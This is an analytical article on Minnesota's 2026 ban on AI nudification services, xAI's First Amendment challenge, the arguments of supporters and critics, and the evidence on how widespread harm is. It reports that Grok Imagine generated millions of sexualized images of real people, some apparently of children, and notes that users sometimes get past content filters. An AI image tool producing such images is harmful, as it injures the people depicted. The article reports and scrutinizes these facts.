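# The dispute between free speech and child safety over Minnesota's ban on AI nudification

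## The ban, the lawsuit and the two sides

Nudification is the use of software to make a realistic image of a real person's intimate body parts that the original picture did not show. The user supplies an ordinary photograph, often one copied from social media, and the program returns a picture or video in which the same person appears undressed or in a sexual act. Some programs do only this, while others are general image generators that will do it if a user asks and no filter stops them.

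In May 2026 Minnesota became the first US state to ban nudification services. The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, now section 325E.91 of the state's statutes, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from nudifying a picture of an identifiable person or letting users do so. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $500,000, and the person shown can also sue. Services that require substantial technological or artistic skill from the user are exempt. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and a federal appeals court has blocked enforcement since October 2 while the case continues, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

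The law applies to providers of nudification tools and to anyone who advertises their services. A person who uses the tools faces no penalty under it, though they may well break some other law. This distinction is easy to get wrong. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*, published by the legislature's own news service, said the bill would prohibit a user from using the tools.

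Grok Imagine, the product at the center of the lawsuit, is a general image generator that accompanies xAI's chatbot, Grok. It is available through the social media platform X and elsewhere. It creates images from written requests and alters pictures that users upload. Unless a filter blocks the request, the same tool that restores an old family photograph can make a classmate appear nude. FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company* reports that xAI has belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. In January, after governments around the world objected to sexualized images of women and children made with Grok, xAI announced that it had blocked the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing. Minnesota's legislators took up their bill the next month.

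### From one man's victims to a state law

The bill's origins predate the Grok scandal. In June 2024 a Minnesotan named Molly Kelley learned that a close family friend had taken photographs from her social media and turned them into pornographic images and videos. He had done the same to about 80 women in the state, MPR News reported in *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). Kelley told MPR News that the law left it to victims to prove that someone had distributed the images, which they sometimes could not do.

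That complaint is why House File 1606 takes the unusual approach of targeting the tool used to make fake intimate images. A dissemination law punishes sharing such an image, but this bill applies even if the user never showed it to anybody.

Kelley and two other women targeted by the same man testified to a House committee on February 19, 2026. The later dates come from the state's main court brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A second House committee received testimony on March 26. The House passed the bill 132 to 1 on April 23, and the Senate passed it 65 to 0 on April 29. Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, to take effect on August 1.

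Representative Drew Roach, a Republican from Farmington, cast the only vote against the bill. Roach called the material vile and wanted its makers punished, but argued on the House floor that the legislature was attacking a software manufacturer when it should be pursuing the perpetrators "with the full force of the law." Roach added that the bill would not stop anyone who knew how to make such an image unaided. Representative Jessica Hanson, the sponsor, replied that making the image is the root of the problem and that existing law misses many of the people who do it. The dispute has continued in the lawsuit, where xAI points to state and federal laws against fake intimate images as less restrictive ways to reach the same end, and Ellison's office answers that those laws have not worked.

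Legislators' agreement did not extend far beyond nudification. An amendment that would have required age checks on websites with a large share of pornographic content split the House along party lines and failed.

### What xAI concedes and what it contests

xAI's 38-page complaint names Attorney General Keith Ellison, who enforces the law, as the defendant. It gives away a good deal at the start. The company does not dispute that Minnesota has an interest in stopping people from spreading AI-made nudes of real people who never agreed to them, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*. Its terms of service already forbid users to nudify other people, and it says that it suspends accounts that break the rule.

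xAI objects that the ban also covers images whose subject agreed to them, images that people make of themselves, and pictures of body parts that people routinely show in public. Its other objection is that the law gives providers no safe harbor, meaning a rule that would protect them from liability if they took specified precautions.

The two sides agree in part, though perhaps less than the state suggests. Ellison's office writes that xAI concedes a compelling interest in blocking "AI-generated sexual imagery," but the sentence it quotes from xAI's papers is narrower and refers to the dissemination of nude images without consent. The federal district judge, Donovan Frank, also took the wider view. In a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), he wrote that xAI does not dispute the state's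 interest in curbing the *generation* of such images.

Much of the dispute depends on that word. If the state's legitimate concern begins when somebody shares a picture, a law against sharing looks like the natural remedy and a ban on the tool looks excessive. Ellison's office maintains that the injury happens as soon as the picture exists, in which case a law against sharing always comes too late to prevent it.

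### Who is arguing

xAI has allies who do not much like it. The libertarian magazine Reason put its objection into the headline of *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026); "people" is loose, since the penalties fall on providers, but the worry about lawful pictures is the one that xAI raises. Techdirt, a technology policy site, published *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), and the title is a fair summary of the article. Its author, Mike Masnick, thinks that society should shun nudification apps and the people who use them, and that the law is nonetheless "ridiculously overbroad."

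Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Minnesota, is the most measured of the critics. In *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), an MPR News interview from the week of the filing, he called the law's aim noble and worthy but said xAI had strong arguments against the law. He also thought Minnesota had a better chance in court than California, where a court had largely blocked a law on deceptive AI images of election candidates, because fake intimate images are easier to regulate than political speech. By November the case was on appeal, and Kosseff wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026) that it may settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable.

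Ellison leads the defense in court and in public. In *The Absurdity of a “Right” to Nudify Children*, Ellison (2026) presents the law as consumer and child protection, and describes xAI as claiming a right to distribute a tool whose primary purpose is stripping real people of their clothes. That description fits a dedicated undressing app better than it fits Grok Imagine, and this difference is one reason the case is hard. The bill's sponsors, Hanson in the House and Senator Erin Maye Quade, both belong to the state's Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party. Hanson says that Musk and other companies profit from the exploitation of women and children. Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, have taken the same side, arguing that technology must not help predators target children.

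### The legal ideas

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government, including state governments, from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts generally treat pictures as speech. Ellison's office relies on two kinds of speech that the Supreme Court has held to be unprotected: child pornography, in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), and obscenity, in *Miller v. California* (1973). Obscenity is a narrow category because the material must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nudity alone does not make a picture obscene.

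*Ferber* concerned child pornography made with real children. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly computer-made images. It did not rule on altered photographs of identifiable children, the kind nudification produces, but it remarked that these are closer to the images in *Ferber* because they affect the interests of real children. Nobody in the Minnesota case argues that the state must tolerate such pictures, and Kosseff told MPR News that there is no debate about whether government may regulate intimate images of children.

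The law on fake nudes of adults is less settled. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images because the law passed the strictest constitutional test. The court did not place the images entirely outside the First Amendment, so a state still has to justify restricting them. Ellison's office overstates the decision when it cites *Casillas* to list "revenge porn," meaning sexual images shared without the subject's consent, as a third kind of unprotected speech.

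How much the state must prove depends on the kind of law it has written. A content-based law restricts speech because of what the speech communicates, as a ban on posters that criticize the mayor would. Courts apply strict scrutiny to these laws, and few survive it. The state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A less restrictive alternative counts against the state only if it would work at least as well as the law. A content-neutral law, such as a ban on all posters over a certain size, faces an easier test called intermediate scrutiny. The state must have a substantial interest that it would serve less well without the law, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

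xAI says that the nudification ban is content-based, since whether a provider has broken it depends on what a picture shows. Ellison's office says that the ban regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature, and borrows a comparison from a federal appeals court: selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores is not the same thing as reading the books. The comparison is a good one for an app that only undresses people. It is weaker for the ban as written, because nobody can tell whether a provider has violated it without looking at the output and asking which body part appears and how real it looks. That need not be fatal, as the Supreme Court has allowed that a rule may require some evaluation of speech and still be neutral. But if the courts do call the law content-based, Minnesota's task becomes much harder.

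xAI has brought a facial challenge, which is a claim that a law is invalid as written. The alternative is an as-applied challenge, a claim that the state cannot constitutionally use the law against a particular party in particular circumstances. Facial challenges are hard to win. Outside free speech cases the challenger must usually show that the law has no valid applications at all. In free speech cases the bar is lower, because of the doctrine of overbreadth: a court may strike down a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses.

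The comparison is a ratio, which invented numbers may help explain. Suppose the ban would stop a thousand images, of which 990 are fakes of unwilling women and children and ten are jokes about politicians. A court would probably not strike down the law over the ten jokes, although it might still protect them one at a time. If the jokes and consensual pictures came to 400 of the thousand, the law would be at serious risk of being struck down. The courts have set no threshold between these cases. No one seems to know the real figures either, and Ellison's office stresses that xAI, which has the burden of proof, has offered none for the lawful images it says the ban would catch.

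Overbreadth also lets a challenger rely on the rights of other people whom the law would silence, although a party can normally assert only its own. xAI wants to assert its users' rights in this way. Ellison's office replies that the company cannot speak for people who want to make nudified images, because it forbids them to do so and has sued some of them.

An injunction is a court order that requires someone to do or stop doing something. A preliminary injunction stops enforcement of a law while the lawsuit continues, which can take years. A temporary restraining order does the same for a short time in an emergency. Federal courts in Minnesota weigh four factors before granting either: how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm (harm that money cannot later repair) in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and the public interest.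 To stop enforcement of a statute, the challenger must show that it will probably win, not just that it has a fair chance.

A judge can therefore deny an injunction without deciding whether the law is constitutional. According to the case tracker AI Challenge Watch, Judge Frank did so in September in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, citing mainly xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm.

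## What Prince Harry, Meghan and other supporters argued

Prince Harry and Meghan took a public position on the ban the day before it took effect. *Can we all agree technology should not enable predators to target children?* (Office of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, 2026) is dated August 2026 but describes the law as taking effect "tomorrow," so the couple's staff presumably finished it on July 31. Judge Frank denied xAI a temporary restraining order the same day.

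The couple call the law, which passed the Minnesota Senate 65-0, an example of "leadership fit for the digital age," but do not discuss the First Amendment. They explain that nudification apps let people make nude images of others, sometimes children, without their consent. They cite statistics on deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures and videos, and then turn to Congress. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to share intimate images, real or fake, without consent. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let the people in such images sue, has passed the Senate twice, but the House has never voted on it. The couple suggest that the reason "may lie" in the technology industry's efforts to protect its "bottom line," and cite xAI's lawsuit as an example.

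xAI's lawsuit is weak evidence about the DEFIANCE Act because it challenged a state law that had already passed, and the couple name no company that lobbied against the federal bill. They are also imprecise about dates. They describe three sets of lawsuits over Grok as new "just this week," but the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites a June 3 newspaper report of one of them, brought by a British member of Parliament.

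The couple also describe the state as unanimous. The Senate vote was unanimous, but Roach cast the only no vote in the House. His dissent does little to weaken their point, since he objected only to the remedy. The margin cannot settle the constitutional question, because the First Amendment limits even unanimous legislatures. Judge Frank did give the vote some weight. When he compared the harms on each side in September, he noted that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously," a phrase the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted.

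Eric Hal Schwartz, a freelance columnist, praises the statement in TechRadar's *Minnesota showed why Harry and Meghan are right about Grok* for returning attention to the people these tools can hurt. He accepts that courts must balance free speech against public safety and that this is not simple, but he thinks the couple are right to put the human cost ahead of "legal theory."

Schwartz quotes an opening that is not in the statement on the couple's website. In his version, they begin "Technology should not enable predators to target children" and then, after a "Yet," ask why one of the world's largest technology companies sued to stop the law. The website version begins with the Senate vote, and its closest match to Schwartz's first line is the title, which is a question. His other quotations match. Perhaps the couple's office sent reporters a different text or edited the page later; TechRadar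 does not explain. The "Yet" matters more than the mismatch because it presents the lawsuit as conflicting with a principle that xAI does not dispute.

### Ellison, Hanson and the governor

Ellison published his post, which is partly a legal argument, on July 29, two days after xAI sued. He writes that the ban regulates products and leaves ideas and opinions alone. He adds that the speech at issue is not xAI's, because it is "the use of someone else's body and face." The second argument is too broad as a general rule, since caricatures, biographies and news photographs also use other people's faces. It is more persuasive when limited to sexual degradation, which Ellison turns to next.

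Ellison also makes the ban sound narrower than it is. He says it targets "commercial" nudification services, but the operative sentence, in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology* (2026), contains no such limit and applies whether or not anybody pays to use the service. He also lists general AI art among the exemptions, but the ban applies to Grok Imagine, which makes general AI art, whenever a user succeeds in nudifying somebody.

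Ellison uses the rest of the post to accuse xAI of "manufacturing abuse at scale" for profit and to allege that Musk and the current federal administration had ties to Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. He does not connect Epstein with Grok or nudification, and the alleged ties have no bearing on whether the ban is constitutional.

Hanson had responded a day earlier in *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota House of Representatives, 2026). She calls nudification "simply an indefensible tool of AI" and says bullies use it to humiliate classmates and stalkers use it to intimidate their targets. She predicts that the surge in abusive images will lead to physical violence against children, but offers no evidence for the link. She also says she looks forward to hearing Musk explain nudification's redeeming qualities.

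That challenge misplaces the burden of proof, because outside obscenity law, nobody in the United States has to prove that a picture has redeeming qualities before the First Amendment protects it. According to MPR News' *Elon Musk's company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026), xAI defends "humorous, scientific, artistic, satirical or innocuous images" that it says the ban would catch by mistake. Its complaint illustrates this with pictures of President Trump and Musk in scant clothing. xAI is therefore not defending nudification in the sense that Hanson has in mind.

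Governor Walz's statement on signing the bill was milder. According to CBS News, he said it made clear that creating fake, non-consensual intimate images is unacceptable. Most supporters also describe the law as targeting non-consensual images, though the ban applies even if the person in the picture agreed.

### Making the image as the injury

Supporters of the ban argued that a fake intimate image harms the person in it as soon as it exists. In *Protect Victims*, a handout available to legislators, RAINN, which operates the National Sexual Assault Hotline, says a victim is harmed every time somebody creates such material without consent. Molly Kelley, whose case gave rise to the bill, likewise places the harm "at creation" in The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026).

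The three women who testified on February 19 described how discovering the images had affected them. Kelley was six months pregnant then, and her doctors worried about her health. She stopped going in to work because she did not know where the images were. Jessica Guistolise was afraid to leave the house for weeks. She had to tell her employer's human resources staff about the images and expects to do so again in every future job, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*. Megan Hurley missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt while she recovered and helped identify and notify the other women. She had taken the images to her local police and the FBI, and told the committee that under current law there was "no path to justice for us."

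Accounts differ on whether the man ever shared the pictures. Kelley told The 19th that they existed only on his computer; she had searched pornography sites for them. RAINN's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026) says the images went out "across the internet," and Hurley testified that convincing videos of her would be online forever. A dissemination law could in principle have applied to the man if he posted the pictures, but not if he kept them to himself. If he did keep them to himself, Kelley's case is a very clear example of the gap that the sponsors wanted to close.

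The women's distress was real on either account, but much of it came from not knowing who had the pictures and from fear that they would surface. Kelley is still waiting for hers to surface. Ellison's lawyers make a somewhat different claim in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office brief, that the injury to dignity occurs "at the moment of nudification," even if the person never learns of it. No witness could confirm this, because anyone who testifies about being nudified has already found out. It is a moral claim about what people owe one another, and testimony about fear and lost work does not prove it, though I suspect most people agree with it when the subject is a child.

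xAI replies that the state has one interest when a user makes an image and another when the user also spreads it. Ellison's lawyers answer that Grok Imagine disseminates every image the moment it delivers the result to the user who asked for it. On that definition nobody could make a picture with an online tool without also spreading it, so the answer abolishes xAI's distinction without showing what is wrong with it.

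The ban itself creates a harder problem for the state. Its technical-skill exemption covers Photoshop, which a skilled person can use to produce the same fake. If the injury lies in the existence of the picture, the woman in it is no better off because an expert made it by hand. Ellison's lawyers recommend Photoshop as a lawful alternative for satirists, partly because people could more easily recognize the result as fake, but that depends on the user's skill. The exemption makes better sense if the state's main worry is how quickly and easily unskilled people can now produce these images, which is an argument about tools.

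### Stopping the tool before the pictures spread

When the bill passed, Senator Maye Quade argued in the RAINN release that nothing would protect people in the state except making companies block nudification in their own products. Kelley said parents can post fewer photographs and lock their accounts, but none of that can reach "the phone in someone else's hand." She told legislators that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and have a pornographic fake before the next lesson.

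Ellison's lawyers compare a law against sharing the images to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. They add that removal rules work only after somebody has seen the image and found a platform willing to act, and that prosecutors need a human offender whom police can identify and state courts can reach. Sandi Johnson, RAINN's senior legislative policy counsel, told a House committee that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

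Johnson's point is a good one, but it does not apply to the women who testified, because they knew who had made the pictures. He had broken no law, but a law against *making* such images without consent could have made his conduct illegal without restricting the software. Roach's preference for pursuing the perpetrator therefore suits Kelley's case better than the cases Johnson had in mind.

RAINN also compared the ban to Minnesota's response to methamphetamine. When the drug was spreading, Johnson said, the state went after the chemicals used to make it. The comparison helps the critics as much as it helps RAINN. The best known of those chemicals, pseudoephedrine, is a cold medicine that pharmacies still sell, with quantity limits and identity checks. The rules preserved the legitimate use and specified what precautions sellers had to take. A comparable rule for image generators would contain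 a safe harbor, which xAI complains the ban lacks. However, some nudification services advertise with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want," according to Johnson's testimony, and it is hard to think of a legitimate use that such a rule would preserve for them.

Supporters of the ban and xAI disagree about how much it would affect other uses of the company's service. Maye Quade told FOX 9 that her bill "simply requires" services to turn off their nudification functions. xAI wrote in its complaint that it would have to limit its service in Minnesota, and that restored family photographs and satirical pictures would suffer. Ellison's lawyers respond that xAI admitted in its own declaration that it can disable the feature selectively. The two accounts may be compatible. The passage the state quotes from the declaration refers to deactivating an "image-editing feature." If that means editing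 photographs in general, xAI can turn it off, as the state says, but doing so would also stop the family photographs, as xAI says. A filter that blocked only nudification would spare them, but users sometimes get past filters, and the ban makes no allowance for a provider that tried to prevent nudification.

Victoria Pickering of the Minnesota Coalition Against Sexual Assault also helped explain the law in a television interview shortly before it took effect. The accompanying article, FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* (2026), does not quote her, so it links the coalition to the campaign without giving its arguments.

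### Profit and responsibility

Supporters repeatedly raise the issue of profit. "Those that profit from pain should be held to account," said Stefan Turkheimer, RAINN's vice president of public policy. Hanson told MPR News that companies say they are not to blame for what people choose to do, "but at the same time, you're providing the tool, right?" Schwartz agrees that Grok remains responsible for a feature even when someone else types the request.

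The argument about responsibility is much stronger than the one about profit. A company that designs a tool, knows how people abuse it and could prevent the abuse cheaply is in a different position from a company that sells pencils. The ban does not mention profit, and Maye Quade's own complaint, in the FOX 9 article, was about companies that offer the technology "for free online." Newspapers make money too, and when Ellison's lawyers distinguish xAI from a newspaper that won a First Amendment case, they argue that the newspaper was itself speaking and do not rely on who was making money.

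The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which defends constitutional rights and might have been expected to oppose the bill, was also persuaded by the responsibility argument and wrote to the House commerce committee in support. Its policy associate, Mohamed (2026), liked that civil penalties against owners would deter nudification "while not criminalizing individuals for what could be considered free speech."

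This compromise is attractive, but it concedes that some users may be exercising a constitutional right. A heavy penalty on the provider can silence those users as effectively as prosecuting them, because the provider will stop serving them. xAI builds much of its case on that effect. Hanson answers that the Constitution does not protect "providing a tool like that," but this is the point in dispute.

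### Whether xAI's motive matters

The Duke and Duchess accuse xAI of "mitigating risk to their bottom line," and Hanson accuses it of greed. Ellison's lawyers made a more restrained version of the charge in their brief against a temporary restraining order, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), weighing the company's "monetary interests" against the privacy of Minnesotans. xAI presents itself as defending its users' freedom of expression. Neither side has produced evidence of what the company's executives were thinking.

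A financial motive is nonetheless plausible, because the ban's penalties are heavy and SpaceX, xAI's parent, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for potential losses in litigation over Grok and other matters. But supporters often conflate fear of liability with a wish to keep selling nudified pictures. The couple's phrase fits fear of liability, while Hanson and Ellison plainly mean that xAI wants to keep selling the pictures. Ellison's lawyers weaken that claim when they write that complying would cost xAI little because it can adjust its tool. There is some evidence for the claim, though. The 19th notes that xAI marketed Grok as readier than its rivals to answer "spicy" questions, which suggests that permissiveness was part of its appeal.

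Even if xAI cares only about money, its motives would not affect whether the ban is valid. A court considers what the law restricts and whether the state can justify it, and a greedy plaintiff can be right about both. American courts require plaintiffs to show some injury of their own, so almost every business that challenges a law has a selfish reason for doing so.

The company's interests, unlike its motives, matter in two ways. If it stands to lose only money, it will struggle to show irreparable harm. Its interests also affect whether it can speak for its users. Ellison's lawyers say it can't, because it bans people who nudify others. They are right about a man who wants a fake nude of his neighbor, but less clearly right about someone who wants a joke picture of the president in swimwear, because the company and that customer appear to want the same thing.

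Judge Frank's reliance on xAI's delay in suing did not depend on the company's motive either. *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate." That finding is about urgency, and a well-intentioned company could also have waited too long to sue.

### Did xAI claim a right to nudify children?

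Ellison's title describes xAI as claiming a "right" to nudify children. *Elon Musk's Grok sues Minnesota for right to keep 'nudifying' images* (Olds, 2026) makes a similar charge, although Olds admits that this is "not exactly how xAI words it."

Both xAI and Ellison's own lawyers describe the lawsuit quite differently from his post. xAI wrote that Minnesota "likely has a compelling interest" in preventing people from creating and distributing nudes of others without consent. It objects that the statute "extends far beyond that goal," News From The States reports. Ellison's lawyers tell the court that xAI "effectively concedes" that the ban has constitutional applications, and their first example is pornographic images of children. Conceding that a state may ban such images is hard to reconcile with claiming a constitutional right to make them.

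It is fairer to say that xAI claims a right to offer an image editor without paying for every nudified picture a user manages to get out of it. Critics can call that claim mistaken, or even shameful given Grok's record, without misrepresenting it.

There is some truth in Ellison's title, because xAI asked the court to strike down the entire ban. If xAI succeeds, Minnesota will lose the ban on nudified pictures of children as well as on those that joke about presidents, and will have to rely on its other laws, including those against child sexual abuse material.

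## How strong the evidence of harm is

The women who testified for the ban left little doubt that nudification can do serious damage. It is harder to establish how often it happens and to whom, and supporters have mostly cited statistics to show this. Minnesota does not need exact numbers to show a compelling interest, because xAI concedes much of that point, but the numbers matter more for the overbreadth claim.

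### The January count of Grok's images

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. On January 22, 2026, it estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The period ran from December 29, when X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, to January 8.

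The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in those days. Red Hot Cyber reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified each one by photorealism, sexual content and the age of the person shown, and that researchers checked the images of children by hand. A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualized images, or 65 percent of the sample. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images gave the published totals of 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 that appeared to show children.

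Those totals look more exact than they are. Sampling error barely affects the larger one, but the estimate for children is based on 101 pictures, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. That interval does not account for misjudged ages. The group counted only people who looked clearly under 18, so it probably missed some older teenagers.

The definition of "sexualized" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The definition, which appears in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covers sexual positions and sexual fluids, but also anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing." It therefore includes a realistic picture of an adult in an ordinary swimsuit, as well as a schoolgirl's "before-school selfie" that a user altered to put her in a bikini, which few people would call harmless. The researchers took steps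 to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, so the 23,000 figure can't be treated as a count of it.

Minnesota's ban uses a different definition from the study's. The ban's list of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, so it may cover many of the bikini edits. But it would not cover images of fully clothed people in sexual poses, which the study counts. Nobody has checked which images in the sample meet the statute's definition.

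The group also acknowledged that it had not examined users' requests or the original photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. It could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs and how many Grok had generated from a written description. It also could not tell whether an original photograph was already revealing or whether the person in it had agreed to the edit, so the data do not distinguish a woman who puts herself in a bikini from a man who does it to a colleague.

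In another respect, the study undercounts, because it covered only what Grok posted publicly on X. Users of the separate Grok app and website could make images in private. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) cites Wired's reporting that Grok Imagine produced far more explicit material than the X account did, including full nudity and sexual acts. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that identifies child sexual abuse material online, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The images the ban mainly targets may therefore have been most common on the app and website, which no one sampled.

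Two other teams counted Grok's public images at about the same time. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of The New York Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by eye (*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Bouchaud (2026) looked for people in "minimal attire" for the research group AI Forensics (*Grok Unleashed*).

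| Study | Dates of the images | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec. 29 to Jan. 8 | 20,000 | Realistic sexualized images of anyone, swimwear included | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan. 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | Dec. 25 to Jan. 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

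The differences are about what one would expect from the different definitions. The agreement also helps to answer a suspicion that the Center for Countering Digital Hate is biased against Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January. It is safe to say that around half of what Grok posted in those days showed people in sexual poses or few clothes.

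Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, tried to count nonconsensual images specifically. On December 31 it found roughly one a minute in the images it observed, which it called a conservative estimate, according to Indicator. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total works out at 190 a minute. Comparing the two figures doesn't show what share of images was nonconsensual, because Copyleaks looked at a narrower stream on a single day, but the gap gives some idea of how much the definition affects the count.

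All these figures describe a peak, so multiplying the 11-day total into an annual one would make no sense. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. X then limited image creation to paying users and, a few days later, blocked requests for real people in revealing clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent, according to AI Forensics.

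Ellison describes the study loosely. His post says that Grok generated "over 20,000 sexualized images of minors in its first two weeks." The number is fair, if anything slightly low, but the study covered the first 11 days of an editing feature, not of the chatbot, which was older. He also writes that Musk's product "generates tens of thousands of sexualized images of children," in the present tense, although the count was by then six months old and X had restricted the feature. His reference to tools that "mass-produce child sexual abuse material" may be true of some tools, but the study did not measure this.

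Minnesota's legislators heard the same figures from RAINN before they voted. In the part of its testimony that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes, RAINN cites the 65 percent, three million and 23,000 figures and describes the images as "photorealistic sexualized images." The quoted part does not mention that swimwear was enough for an image to count as sexualized.

### Where the deepfake percentages come from

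Prince Harry and Meghan's statement uses older numbers. It says that 90 to 95 percent of online deepfakes are nonconsensual pornographic images and that there were 550 percent more deepfake videos in 2023 than in 2019. It also says that 98 percent of deepfake videos are pornography and that 99 percent of the people they target are women. The wording nearly matches UN Women's *AI-powered online abuse*, which attributes the 90 to 95 percent figure to "research" without naming any.

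The other three figures all come from one report, Security Hero's *2023 State of Deepfakes*. FactCheckNI, a fact-checking service in Northern Ireland, established this when politicians there used the figures. Security Hero is a company that runs a website about protection from online identity fraud, according to Euronews (2023). For the report, it counted 95,820 deepfake videos and reviewed 85 online channels and more than 100 websites.

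The 550 percent figure comes from comparing that count with an earlier one by another company. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that develops detection technology. They classed 96 percent of the videos as pornographic, and every pornographic video showed a woman. Ajder acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that the data had limitations (*World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*). The two companies used similar methods, so the comparison has some basis, but part of the rise could reflect a more thorough search.

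Both companies searched deepfake forums, websites devoted to deepfakes and popular pornography sites. Searching those sites will turn up a lot of pornography, so the 96 and 98 percent figures depend partly on where the researchers looked. FactCheckNI concluded that the evidence supported the politicians' claims, which is true in the sense that the reports contain those figures.

Both totals count videos posted online, which is different from what Minnesota banned. They exclude, for example, a nudified photograph that a boy shows to his friends on his phone. According to a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* that FactCheckNI reproduces, 99 percent of the abuse on the deepfake pornography sites that Deeptrace studied targeted female entertainers. A count of those videos does not measure harm to schoolchildren. Neither report could have included Grok Imagine, which did not yet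 exist.

The figures also change as people repeat them. A policy brief from UN Women (2026) describes the 550 percent increase between 2019 and 2023 as "an annual increase". If the number of videos had grown at that rate every year, Security Hero would have found about 26 million, not 95,820. RAINN's handout for Minnesota's legislators, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes, says that 96 percent of manipulated images in 2023 were nonconsensual, sexually explicit and of women. That looks very much like Deeptrace's figure for videos in 2019.

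The same handout has more relevant numbers, which the couple did not use. It reports that more than 24 million people used nudification apps in a single month, and that 16 nudification websites received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Visit counts don't show how many people were victimized, since one person may return many times and another may leave without uploading anything. But these figures at least concern the services the ban addresses, and they suggest demand was large well before Grok's feature arrived.

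### Children and teenagers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they count people rather than files. In late 2025, researchers asked 641 women who work as journalists, activists and human rights defenders about online abuse. Madhyamam reports that 6 percent said someone had targeted them with deepfakes or manipulated media, and twice as many, 12 percent, said someone had shared personal or intimate images of them without consent. Women in public life are more likely to be targeted than most women, so the 6 percent figure does not apply to women in general.

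Neither the couple's statement nor Ellison's post cites a survey asking teenagers whether anyone had made a fake nude of them or of someone they know, which would be more relevant to the ban than any count of celebrity videos. Ellison's lawyers rely instead on incidents from the legislature's files. Tenth-grade girls told their school that boys in their class had made explicit fakes of them and were passing the pictures around. Boys in several states used nudification apps on photos from proms and other school events, and some shared the results on the school bus or in the lunchroom. Federal prosecutors charged a Minnesota school district employee who had photographed children in his care and used AI to turn the pictures into abuse images.

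These cases prove that nudification happens in schools and that the perpetrators are sometimes children, but they don't establish what share of schools is affected.

Child-protection organizations publish counts, and some have risen sharply. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026) identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It placed 65 percent of them in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43 percent of the criminal videos made without AI. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the illegal AI images it assessed.

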